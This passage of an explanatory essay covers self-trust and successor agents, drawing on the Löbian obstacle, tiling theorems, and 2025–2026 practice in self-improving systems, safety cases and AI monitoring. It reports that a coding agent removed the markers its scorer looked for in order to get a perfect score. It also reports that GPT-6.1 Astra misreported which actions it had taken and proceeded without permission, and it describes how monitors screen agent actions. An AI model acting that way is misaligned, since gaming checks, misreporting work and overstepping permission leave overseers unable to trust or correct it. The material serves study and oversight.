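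The agent that always waits starts with a promised value of 1. After *n* days, that value should equal the reward collected so far plus the discounted value of what remains, γⁿ·Vₙ. Without discounting, the equation always holds, because the collected reward is 0 and the remaining value is 1 for every *n*. With γ = 0.99, the discounted remaining value is less than 0.00005 after 1,000 days, so nearly all the promised value must already have arrived. An agent that had only waited would have violated the equation long before then.

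This protection depends on correct estimates. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent overrates the next day's situation at 1.02. Waiting then looks worth 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, more than the 1 it gets from pressing, so the agent waits. If it updates its estimate with the equation, the new value is 1.0098. Waiting now looks worth 0.9997, so the agent presses after one update, and a second update returns the estimate to exactly 1. If the estimate is frozen at 1.02, the agent makes the same comparison every day and never presses.

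A patient agent corrects itself more slowly. With γ = 0.9999 and one update a day, an agent that starts with an estimate of 1.02 waits for 198 days. With γ = 1 it never recovers, because each update sets the estimate to max(1, 1.02), which is still 1.02. A designer could cap the estimate at 1, the most the agent can earn here, but this works only when the agent overrates the best possible outcome. If pressing earned 0.5 on a scale that runs up to 1, an estimate of 0.51 would cause the same delay and stay under the cap.

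Updating can also fail if each update brings a new error. Suppose the learning process adds 0.02 to every estimate. The estimate climbs towards 2, because 0.99 × 2 + 0.02 = 2, and the agent waits forever even though it updates daily and discounts the future. An added error of 0.01 would do no harm, since the estimate would settle at 1.01 and waiting would look worth 0.9999. So a learned agent must discount the future enough to outweigh the regular errors in its estimates.

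Training on completed runs also lets a system check its value estimates against actual rewards. If a run stops after 1,000 days with the button unpressed, the system receives a reward of 0 and can lower its estimate for waiting. An agent that reasons in T–0 gets no such correction. But for a task longer than any training run, a learned system may also have only its own next estimate to check against.

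### Successors that sometimes err

Real successors make mistakes, which gives an agent a reason to press now, but a learned agent may fail to detect that reason. Suppose there is a small chance *d* each day that the successor loses the goal for good. Waiting is then worth at most 1 − *d*, so an agent that knows this presses at once, however small *d* is. The risk acts as a discount that comes from the environment. But to act on it, a learned agent has to estimate the value of waiting with an error smaller than *d*. If *d* is one in a million, an estimate that is off by 1% is far too coarse to detect the risk.

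A mistake that later agents can correct has a different effect. Suppose a successor that ought to press sometimes forgets, but the next one may still press. Without discounting, one forgotten press loses no value, so the chance of such mistakes gives the first agent no reason to press sooner.

Mistakes can also lead a successor to press. Suppose agents choose partly at random, with a probability for each action proportional to a starting weight times e^(αU), where U is the action's estimated value and α measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. If pressing and waiting look equally good and have equal weights, each agent presses with probability 1/2, and the chance that somebody presses within ten days is 1,023 in 1,024. The agents' randomness makes their promise that somebody will press true.

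This safeguard weakens as the agents get better at following their estimates. If waiting looks better by 0.01 and α is 1,000, the chance of a press on any given day falls to about 1 in 22,000, so the average wait is about 60 years.

### Trust in later beliefs

An agent might learn to trust its later judgement without assuming that it is perfect. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and refines them over time. A computer can run it, whereas Christiano and his co-authors proved only that a suitable P exists. The algorithm treats probabilities as market prices. The defining condition is that no trader who computes its bets efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

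One consequence is a form of self-trust. Roughly, if the algorithm considers only the cases in which it will later give φ a probability above 70%, it already gives φ a probability of about 70% or more in those cases. This holds only approximately and in the long run, and that looseness lets the result avoid the paradoxes of self-reference.

Approximate trust is enough to revive much of the argument for waiting. Suppose the agent on day *n* waits whenever it gives Later(*n*) a probability of at least 0.99. If tomorrow's probability for Later(*n* + 1) is below 0.99, the next agent presses and Later(*n*) is true. If it is 0.99 or more, self-trust makes Later(*n* + 1) about 99% likely. Either way, today's probability for Later(*n*) is about 0.99 or higher. This sketch doesn't prove that everybody waits, because an agent whose probability is just below 0.99 presses. But the theorem doesn't guarantee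 a press either. The market may not correct the agent, because if nobody ever presses, no day settles a bet on that.

### Tiling theorems for agents that weigh probabilities

An agent *tiles* if it is content to create successors of its own design, which do the same in turn. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, and takes this as a sign that tiling results could be much simpler in that setting.

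Armstrong's point depends on a small loss of certainty. The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then φ". Suppose "provable" now means "provable with an error of at most *b*", and passing from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable" adds a tiny error *f*. The proof then establishes φ only from the assumption that L is provable with an error of at most *b* − *f*. Proving L itself would require deriving φ from the weaker assumption that the error is at most *b*. The two assumptions match only if *f* is zero, so any positive *f* stops the proof. This removes an obstacle to trusting a successor, but Christiano's logic shows that removing it is not enough to get the button pressed.

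Around 2018, a researcher writing as Diffractor made an early attempt at a tiling theorem for agents that maximise expected utility. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* sets out conditions under which such an agent would tile in any environment. A logical inductor meets some of these conditions in the limit, but Diffractor warns that the proof may have serious problems.

Continuous goals caused a problem in later work on logical inductors. If late actions hardly matter, the agent loses almost nothing by letting any other algorithm choose them for a while. A theorem that the agent is approximately as happy with its own design as with the alternatives is then trivially true. With γ = 0.99, for example, everything after day 917 is worth less than 0.0001 in total, so a guarantee accurate to 0.0001 doesn't limit what the agent does from then on. To get a useful result, researchers have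 to rescale the utility so that the value still to come always counts as a full unit.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a tiling theorem in 2025 for agents that use *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent judges a whole policy by the beliefs it held before it observed anything. By their theorem, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself to its best ordinary action. The agent must have coherent beliefs and be *logically omniscient*, which means that it already knows the result of every calculation. The argument compares the two kinds of action:

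1. A self-modification fixes what the agent will do later. By assumption, it is worth the same as some ordinary action now followed by that later choice.
2. This is worth at most as much as the best combination of an ordinary action now and a later choice.
3. The agent assumes that its later self, left alone, will achieve at least the value of that best combination. The name of this assumption is Faith in Joint Argmax.
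4. Two further assumptions, about how the choices coordinate and about the agent's knowledge of its own procedure, show that the best ordinary action already has this value.

Trust in the later self is an assumption here, whereas the guarded chain used a soundness schema. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned paper online by June 2026, tries to justify this assumption through learning. It first shows that if the assumption in step 3 is wrong by at most ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε, because the remaining steps do not enlarge the error. It then considers an agent that faces the same kind of choice in many rounds, sees its rewards and tests its estimates against them. Under further conditions, the average error over all rounds shrinks to zero.

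One of these conditions requires the agent's later choice to be independent of its present one. Without this condition, an agent can choose the worse action. Suppose action X earns 0.9 if the later self does one thing and 0.2 if it does another, while action Y earns 0.8 and 0.1 in the same two cases. X is better in either case. But if the agent believes that X comes with the worse later choice and Y with the better one, it expects 0.2 from X and 0.8 from Y, and picks Y. The paper also considers ways to drop this condition, one of which requires the agent to explore its environment.

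None of these theorems settles the button problem. A theorem that an agent has no strict preference for changing itself compares expected utilities, and in the undiscounted problem waiting and pressing both have an expected utility of 1. A line of agents could therefore satisfy the theorem without ever changing its code or pressing the button. The learning version needs a reward in every round, but a task with no deadline may never produce one. An agent's average error can also go to zero while it errs infinitely often, for example in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one of those rounds could be the only chance to stop a disaster.

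Demski describes the results in *Understanding Trust* as mathematical sketches and expects tiling theorems to need much more work before they yield significant practical advice.

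## How self-improving systems check their successors in 2025 and 2026

Systems that rewrote their own code in 2025 and 2026 tested the changes rather than proving that they were good. Companies that train large AI models also judge each new model by tests and by written arguments that people review. None of these methods uses a soundness schema, but some of the old difficulties return when a guarantee has to cover an unlimited series of changes, or when a program decides which proofs to accept.

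### From proofs to benchmark scores

Schmidhuber introduced the Gödel machine in 2003. One part of the program works on a task while another searches for a proof that a rewrite of its code would increase expected utility. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, starting code and environment. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible version until language models could write code, and some later systems dropped the proof.

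Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that such proofs are impossible in practice. A new testing tool that seems useful may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on the tasks and the language model's training. Their system therefore tries each change and measures the result.

It starts with one coding agent, a small Python program around a language model whose weights never change. The agent can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system does the following:

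1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

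On SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing problems in existing software, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the original agent did all the rewriting, the gains soon levelled off. The improvements held when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the evolved agent solving 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the original agent 19.0%.

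These gains are too large to be luck, but the tests are less reliable for small differences. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not noticeably easier. Part of the drop is probably due to picking the best of many noisy scores, which favours lucky agents.

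An agent can also raise its score without improving. In a side experiment, the researchers scored agents on how rarely they claimed to have used a tool when they had not. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers discovered this by reading the code. T–0's false theorem would be harder to catch by reading code, because it implies nothing false about any particular step.

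### How laboratories approve a new model

Before releasing a model, a company usually runs evaluations for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and publishes the results in a system card. Some companies now also want a *safety case*, an idea from industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

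In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring such documentation earlier, before it continues any large reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, safety cases are still an aspiration. The company doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three parts of the guidelines: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring what it does. The guidelines don't cover deployment.

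People make the final decision. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the training team has to look for weaknesses in the case for a training run and write a dissent, which the team has to answer. Each senior reviewer can then veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

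OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Users kept the older model. This roughly resembles the proof model's comparison with a default, in which an agent without a proof keeps its default.

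OpenAI's evaluations missed failures that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. In August it also held back its largest planned training run until smaller runs gave more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Evidence from small runs supports a large one only if the larger model behaves similarly, an assumption Yudkowsky questioned with his barrel example.

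The written arguments can be weak too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the small sample and the wording of a survey of how people used the model. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their safeguards and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind such an attempt.

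Löb's theorem is no obstacle to these approvals, because each one concerns a single existing model in a stated setting, and the next model needs a new approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes further and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its public release. The people who decide don't have to vouch in advance for an endless line of successors or justify their judgement in a formal theory.

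### When AI does part of the checking

People do less of this work each year. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area the company measured. One limit of the estimate, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes, is the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI systems produced.

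Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. About 30,000 agents work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 1 in 47,000. A separate system reviews records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand. People look at about 50 of these, so they see roughly one record in every one to two million.

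Anyone who relies on the monitor accepts the principle "if the monitor passes an action, the action is acceptable". This resembles the soundness schema, but nobody has to derive it inside the monitor's own system of rules. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a person from checking a random sample of the actions the monitor passed and estimating how often the principle fails. The estimate can still be wrong, because people may also overlook bad actions and a new model may behave badly in ways the sample did not contain.

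### Certificates for an endless series of changes

A system that accepts changes based on noisy tests will eventually accept a bad one by chance. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, by a group at JP Morgan Chase, describes an architecture that requires every change to pass a statistical check and records the result as a certificate. The check builds on Wu and colleagues' 2025 Statistical Gödel Machine, which uses a number called an *e-value* in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires.

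An e-value is like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the new version is better. Suppose the current version passes half of its tests, and the gambler starts with $1. The money grows by 20% each time the new version passes a test and shrinks by 20% each time it fails. If the new version is no better than the old one, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $200 is at most 1 in 200. A system that accepts the change only at $200 therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of accepting a useless change. This holds even if the system checks the total after every test and stops at any point, which is what "anytime-valid" means.

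That limit covers one change, but a series of changes also needs a limit on the total. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent. The designer can set an *error budget*, say 1%, and divide it among the changes. The first change gets 1/2 of the budget, the next 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, so the chance of any wrong acceptance stays below 1% however many changes the system makes.

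The cost is that later changes need more evidence. Change number *n* has an allowance of 0.01/2ⁿ, so the gambler's money has to reach 100 × 2ⁿ dollars. If the new version really passes 60% of its tests, the natural logarithm of the money grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per test. The system then needs about (ln 100 + *n* ln 2)/0.020 tests. This grows in proportion to *n*, by about 34 tests with each change. The first change needs about 260 tests and the thousandth about 34,700, for an improvement of the same size.

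Halving the budget with each change makes later changes need a lot of evidence. The designer could instead give change *n* the fraction 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) of the budget. These fractions also add up to 1, because each equals 1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. The evidence required for change *n* then grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

| Change number | Tests needed if the allowance halves each time | Tests needed with the fraction 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) |
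|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 260 |
| 10 | 570 | 460 |
| 100 | 3,700 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 34,700 | 910 |
| 1,000,000 | 34 million | 1,600 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of wrongly accepting even one change, because an accepted change is hard to undo. It divides this limit among changes on a harmonic schedule, with allowances falling roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these numbers grows without bound, so a designer has to fix the number of changes in advance or make the allowances fall slightly faster.

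The error budget avoids the problem with the ladder of sound theories. An agent on the ladder runs out of theories, but an error allowance is a positive fraction, so it can keep shrinking without reaching zero. The designer also proves the guarantee once, in ordinary mathematics, for all the changes together, and the system proves nothing. We can therefore trust an endless series of changes without needing a false theorem, though the amount of testing required keeps growing.

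The guarantee limits only the chance of accepting a change that does not raise the average score. It does little to rule out rare disasters, so it does not address the argument that small risks of catastrophe add up over many changes. If the evidence for a change falls short of what the gate requires, the system keeps its current version, so a line of systems may stop improving even though every certificate remains correct.

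The standard theorems assume that the tests and data come from outside the learner, but a self-evolving agent helps to produce both. The theorems' guarantees may still hold for such an agent, but the JP Morgan group treats this as an open conjecture. Repeated retraining stabilizes in some cases, provided that each update changes the later data only slightly. This is one reason the group's design keeps the main model frozen and limits the size of each step.

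Their experiments are too small to settle the question. In single runs on 52 software tasks, their methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. The second gain is about as large as the one in the example above, where even the first certificate took 260 tests.

### What has to stay fixed

Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that part of a self-modifying system has to stay unchanged while the rest changes. He points out that the Gödel machine keeps the background for its proofs fixed, while systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine keep their benchmarks fixed. Zhang and colleagues also prevent the agents from changing the archive or how parents are chosen. Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, let an agent edit the procedure that makes the changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*.

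If a system could also replace its gate, the old gate would have to accept that any change the new gate passes is good, including changes nobody has proposed yet. This is the same problem the parent has in the proof model. A designer can avoid it by also running the old gate on every change the new gate passes, but this removes most of the benefit if the new gate was meant to be faster. The designer could also test the new gate on old changes whose effects are known. That gives evidence without a proof, so Löb's theorem does not apply, but the new gate may do worse on changes that differ from the old ones.

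### Learned provers and their checkers

The nearest real counterpart to the proof model is a system in which a trained network proposes proofs and a simple program checks them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in this way. It writes its proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. During training, the network is trained on the proofs that pass, so each version builds on the successes of the one before.

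The network proposes proofs and Lean checks them, like the suggester and checker in Fallenstein and Soares's model, but with mathematical claims in place of actions. Nobody has to trust the network, because Lean checks its proofs the same way even if a later version is far more capable and harder to understand.

Lean's rules form a type theory, in which a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves. Mario Carneiro showed in his 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, that this theory is consistent exactly when a certain extension of ZFC is. The extension adds, for each number *n*, the axiom that there are at least *n* inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Most set theorists expect the extension to be consistent. Lean can prove that ZFC is consistent, whereas T–0 proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

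Lean users don't have to approve a successor before it has found its proofs, as the parent in the formal model did. Every proof exists before anyone relies on it, and users can keep the same checker and run it on each new proof. When programmers release a new version of the checker, they can rerun the old proofs through it, and other people can write independent checkers for the same rules.

The Löbian obstacle would appear if a system acted only on Lean proofs and were to build a successor that did the same without supervision. Lean cannot prove its own soundness schema. For claims about whole numbers, it can prove the schema for ZFC, or for ZFC with any particular finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Such a system would therefore be like an agent that starts from the pooled theory in the background section, and its line of successors would end after a limited number of rewrites.

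Lean does have one shortcut that resembles a trust axiom. The command native_decide accepts the output of a compiled program instead of a proof checked step by step. In effect, it assumes that a claim is true if the program returns yes, and it applies only to claims that a program can decide. A compiler bug could make this assumption false, but the error would concern a particular calculation, whose result Lean could in principle refute by carrying it out step by step. The likely errors in real checkers are of this ordinary kind, and projects that want to avoid them can ban the command.

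Lean checks the proofs AlphaProof finds, but no proof shows that the next round of training will improve the network. None is needed, because a worse network would only find fewer proofs. A similar check on an agent's actions in the world would require a formal description of the world and of the goal, and Lean cannot supply either.

### Tasks that agents leave unfinished

Agents built on language models sometimes leave work undone or pass it on unfinished. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of agents working together to catalogue fourteen ways in which they fail. Some agents stop before the task is complete, and others don't recognise when it is finished. In one example, agents had to write a chess program, and the agent responsible for checking it made sure that the code compiled but did not test whether the program followed the rules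 of chess.

In these cases, as in the button story, a task passes through several agents and nobody completes it. The failures in the study come from vague instructions, lost information and careless checking, and clearer instructions or better checks can fix many of them. The agents in the button story make no mistakes, because each has a valid proof that somebody will press the button. They would still wait even if they were cleverer or communicated perfectly.

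The tests leave little room for endless waiting. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each run has a strict time limit, and an agent gets no credit for a task that its successor might solve. These rules work like the deadline in the earlier button cases. However, the search keeps some low-scoring agents because their descendants may do better. On SWE-bench, scores in the best agent's lineage twice fell from parent to child before improving. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a *clade*, an agent together with its descendants.

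An agent that earns credit through its descendants could in principle defer all improvement to them. Basing the credit on scores that descendants have actually achieved prevents this. A branch that never produces a better agent gets a poor rating, and the search moves to other branches. The button agents, in contrast, give credit for a press that nobody has made yet.

In 2026, OpenAI worried mostly about the opposite failure, in which GPT-6.1 Astra did too much without permission. OpenAI warned that a long-running model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The dishonesty about completed work could hide an unfinished task from a user, but it concerns past work and doesn't depend on trust in a later agent.

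An experiment could separate ordinary lapses from deferral by giving the same agent the same task twice, telling it once that it is the last to work on the task and once that equally capable agents will follow. A careless agent would leave about as much undone in both cases. If an agent finished the task only when it believed it was the last, its expectations about successors would be causing the delay. That would not show that the agent reasons in an unsound theory, since a learned estimate that overrates waiting would produce the same behaviour. Researchers could then lengthen the line of agents. If the failures are ordinary lapses, each further agent is another chance to finish the task, while in the paradox extra agents never help.
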